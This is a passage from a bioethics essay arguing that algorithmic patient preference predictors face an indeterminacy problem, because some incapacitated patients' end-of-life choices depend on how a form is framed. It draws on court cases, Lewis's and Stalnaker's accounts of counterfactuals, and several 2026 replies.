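A predictor that predicted "comfort care" for every patient in the 2013 trial would have scored 34 points higher on forms with comfort care already marked than on forms with life extension already marked. That gap is much larger than the best Swiss model's lead of a few points over the typical surrogate, although the studies asked about different decisions.

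Ana's electricity supplier can forecast a single answer because it knows which form it will send her. A hospital won't give an unconscious patient a form, so there is no particular form for which to predict her answer. If she is among the 34 per cent who follow the form, she has no robust ranking either. An algorithm could still estimate the spread of her answers across forms, but the hospital would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

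The personalised version has the same difficulty in its training data. Questionnaires and forced trade-offs use different response modes, which can produce opposite rankings of the same options. Earp and colleagues suggest giving some data more influence by showing it to the model more often during training, and adjusting how often to improve accuracy. But accuracy has to be measured against some set of answers, and the best adjustment can depend on which set is used.

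*Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) describes the field as a race towards more complex models, on the assumption that more data and better methods will bring predictions closer to patients' unknown preferences. If a patient would follow whatever form she received, better data would show that her choice depended on the form.

### What "would have decided" leaves open

Defenders of substituted judgment might answer that they care about what the patient would have decided, not what she would have ticked on a form. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2006), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that this standard is indeterminate and so gives a surrogate little or no guidance. It does not specify how competent to imagine the patient, or what else to assume about her outlook and the circumstances of her decision.

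A surrogate deciding for S could imagine her as she was the day before she collapsed, healthy and 26, hearing about a stranger in a vegetative state, or after a month of visiting such a patient, or with her parents in the room. The doctor who asks her could describe the feeding as medical treatment or as basic care. If S would have given the same answer in all these situations, the surrogate need not choose between them. Otherwise, "what S would have decided" does not refer to a single decision until somebody says which situation counts.

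Some of these conditions may matter less than expected. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* reports a trial in which researchers encouraged some seriously ill hospital patients to deliberate about life support and made others answer intuitively. The two groups' preferences did not differ in any of four scenarios. So a surrogate may not need to decide how long the imagined patient would deliberate, though the trial compared groups and could have missed individuals whose preferences shifted in opposite directions.

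Courts have run into the same problem. *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals* (Nagasawa, 2008) discusses Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order who fell into a permanent vegetative state during a hernia operation in 1979. Fox had said he agreed with Pope Pius XII that doctors may withdraw a respirator only from a patient who is deeply unconscious and beyond hope. The trial judge asked what Fox would choose if he "became competent for a moment", and concluded that Fox would have the respirator removed.

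The philosopher Edward Wierenga objected that if Fox could answer, he would be conscious, so Fox's own rule would forbid removing the respirator. In the earlier case of a young woman, Karen Quinlan, the court had imagined a patient who is miraculously lucid but knows that she will soon relapse. Wierenga replied that Fox had never commented on that situation, and that a lucid Fox might beg his doctors to keep the respirator going in the hope of another miracle.

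Under Nagasawa's repair, the surrogate asks what a conscious Fox would want done if he considered the real situation, in which Fox is unconscious and beyond hope. Fox had given his opinion on exactly that situation, so the answer is clear.

But the repair fails for John Storar, a 52-year-old with terminal cancer and a mental age of about 18 months. His mother wanted to stop his blood transfusions, and the trial judge agreed that he would have wanted this if he had been able to decide. An appeal court compared the question of what he would have wanted to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" Nagasawa argues that nobody can know what Storar would have wanted, since he had never made a reasoned decision. There may also be two equally close possibilities, one in which a competent Storar stops the transfusions and one in which he continues them.

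### The logic of a question nobody asked

Nagasawa concludes that substituted judgment fails for people who have never been competent, such as small children. But the same kind of tie can arise for competent adults whose answers depend on the form.

"If asked, she would have chosen comfort care" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Philosophers usually evaluate such a statement by considering the possible situations in which somebody asked her and that are otherwise as close as possible to what really happened. In David Lewis's account, the statement is true only if she chooses comfort care in all of these closest situations. Robert Stalnaker's account treats one situation as the closest. When several tie, the statement is true if she chooses comfort care in all of them, false if she does so in none, and otherwise has no determinate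 truth value.

Suppose a hospital gives each patient one of two forms at random, one with comfort care already marked and one with life extension marked. Ana became unconscious before she received a form, and she would have accepted whichever option was marked. Carl also became unconscious before he received one, but for twenty years he had told his doctor and his children that he did not want anyone to prolong his dying. He would have chosen comfort care on either form.

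| Statement | Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|
| If asked, Ana would have chosen comfort care | False | No determinate truth value |
| If asked, Ana would have chosen life extension | False | No determinate truth value |
| If asked on the form that marks comfort care, Ana would have chosen it | True | True |
| If asked, Carl would have chosen comfort care | True | True |

On Lewis's account, an algorithm is therefore wrong whether it outputs "comfort care" or "life extension" for Ana. On Stalnaker's account, neither output is right or wrong. On both accounts there is a fact about what Carl would choose, and an algorithm could get it right.

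Ana's sister might insist that Ana would have chosen one or the other, even if nobody can know which. On Stalnaker's account, she is partly right. "Either she would have chosen comfort care or she would have chosen life extension" is true, because it holds whichever situation one picks as the closest. But neither half of the statement is determinately true, so a predictor still has no correct answer to match. On Lewis's account, both halves are false, so the whole statement is false too.

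Nagasawa notes that, on Lewis's account, the claim about what Storar would have chosen is false if his choice differs among the closest possibilities, so his mother's consent to stopping the transfusions would be invalid. If the same rule applied to continuing them, her consent to that would be invalid too, which is awkward for the courts because the doctors have to do one or the other.

There may often be no tie, because a hospital uses only one form. Halpern and colleagues mention a widely used American directive, Five Wishes, that lists "I want to have life support" first in every scenario. If Ana's hospital used only that form and she tends to pick the first option, then "if asked, she would have chosen life support" may well be true. But it is true largely because of the order of the options, which seems a poor reason to keep her on a ventilator.

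It is uncertain how many patients resemble Carl. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable over time and through changes in health, while about 30 per cent changed unpredictably. This stability is encouraging, but a person who answers one form the same way twice can still answer another form differently.

Sharadin points out that reasonable people can disagree about which facts a model should use and how much weight each should get, for example whether religion should count for more than ethnicity. Two reasonable models may therefore make opposite predictions about the same patient, and he suggests giving them equal weight. This is sensible if we are unsure what Carl prefers, but averaging two forecasts about Ana does not give her a preference.

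### Two replies in 2026

In their April paper, Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully validate a predictor for incapacitated patients, because such patients cannot confirm the answer and those who recover may have changed in the meantime. But Earp and colleagues treat this as a limit on what anyone can know, which affects human surrogates just as much. They would therefore give hypothetical scenarios to people who can still answer and check which method best predicts their replies. Where possible, they would also study people who are about to lose capacity, and ask them again if they recover.

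That is a good reply to doubts about accuracy. If an algorithm predicts more answers correctly than spouses do, families have a reason to consult it, and a spouse is no better able than an algorithm to find a preference that Ana doesn't have. But the reply doesn't solve the indeterminacy problem, because the test counts each person's answer to a scenario as the preference to predict. Giving the same people differently worded scenarios would at least show how many of them change their answers.

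Earp and colleagues also discuss ways to keep the model's output from varying with the wording of the prompt, such as combining the results of several prompts. This would help with Carl, whose wishes do not vary, but it could turn Ana's answer, which depends on the form, into a steady output that looks like a firm wish. Their earlier idea of predicting how certain a patient was is more useful here, since Ana's surrogate would know from an output of "no firm view" to decide on other grounds.

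Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, acknowledge the criticism that people often haven't formed preferences in advance, and that training or testing a model on people's guesses about their future wishes risks circularity. They describe a "digital life model" that would simulate how a person's outlook might change in different circumstances, using evidence about how similar people really responded. Such a model might show that Ana's answer varies, but someone would still have to decide which of the simulated circumstances should count.

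Funer and Hempeler would rather put more effort into digital tools that help people decide in advance. They rank a patient's expressed wishes above any inference about what the patient would have wanted, partly because expressed wishes are better evidence. Their other reason comes from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's argument that an advance directive is an act as well as evidence. Someone who signs one is exercising the right to decide, much like someone who makes a will.

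This reply does answer the indeterminacy problem. If Ana signs a directive, her doctors no longer need to know what she would have decided, because she has decided. It doesn't matter whether she had a preference before she filled it in. She might have decided differently on a different form, but that is also true of many decisions that people are entitled to make.

An act still deserves less respect if someone else steered it. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion from Ballantyne and Style that a predictor could fill in a person's directive for them to approve or edit. The boxes on that form would already be marked, like those in the default trials, so the prediction could lead people to make the choice it predicted. A safer tool would ask people what they want first and tell them how other versions of the form affect people's choices. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised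 Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a more promising tool, still in development, that takes people through structured scenarios and does not treat their preferences as fixed.

Advance planning cannot help S, who is already unconscious, and many people never complete a directive. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that personalised predictors are always one or the other. Carl's case fits "unnecessary", since his children can report what he said, and Ana's fits "unhelpful". But between these cases are people who never talked about life support and whose values all favour the same choice. For them, a predictor could find something true that their relatives don't know.

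If S is like Ana, her family and doctors have to decide on other grounds, usually her best interests. Nagasawa warns that this causes trouble when it is unclear which standard applies and the two standards give opposite results. A predictor that always names a treatment makes this problem harder to see, because it gives the family an apparent wish to follow when S may have had none.
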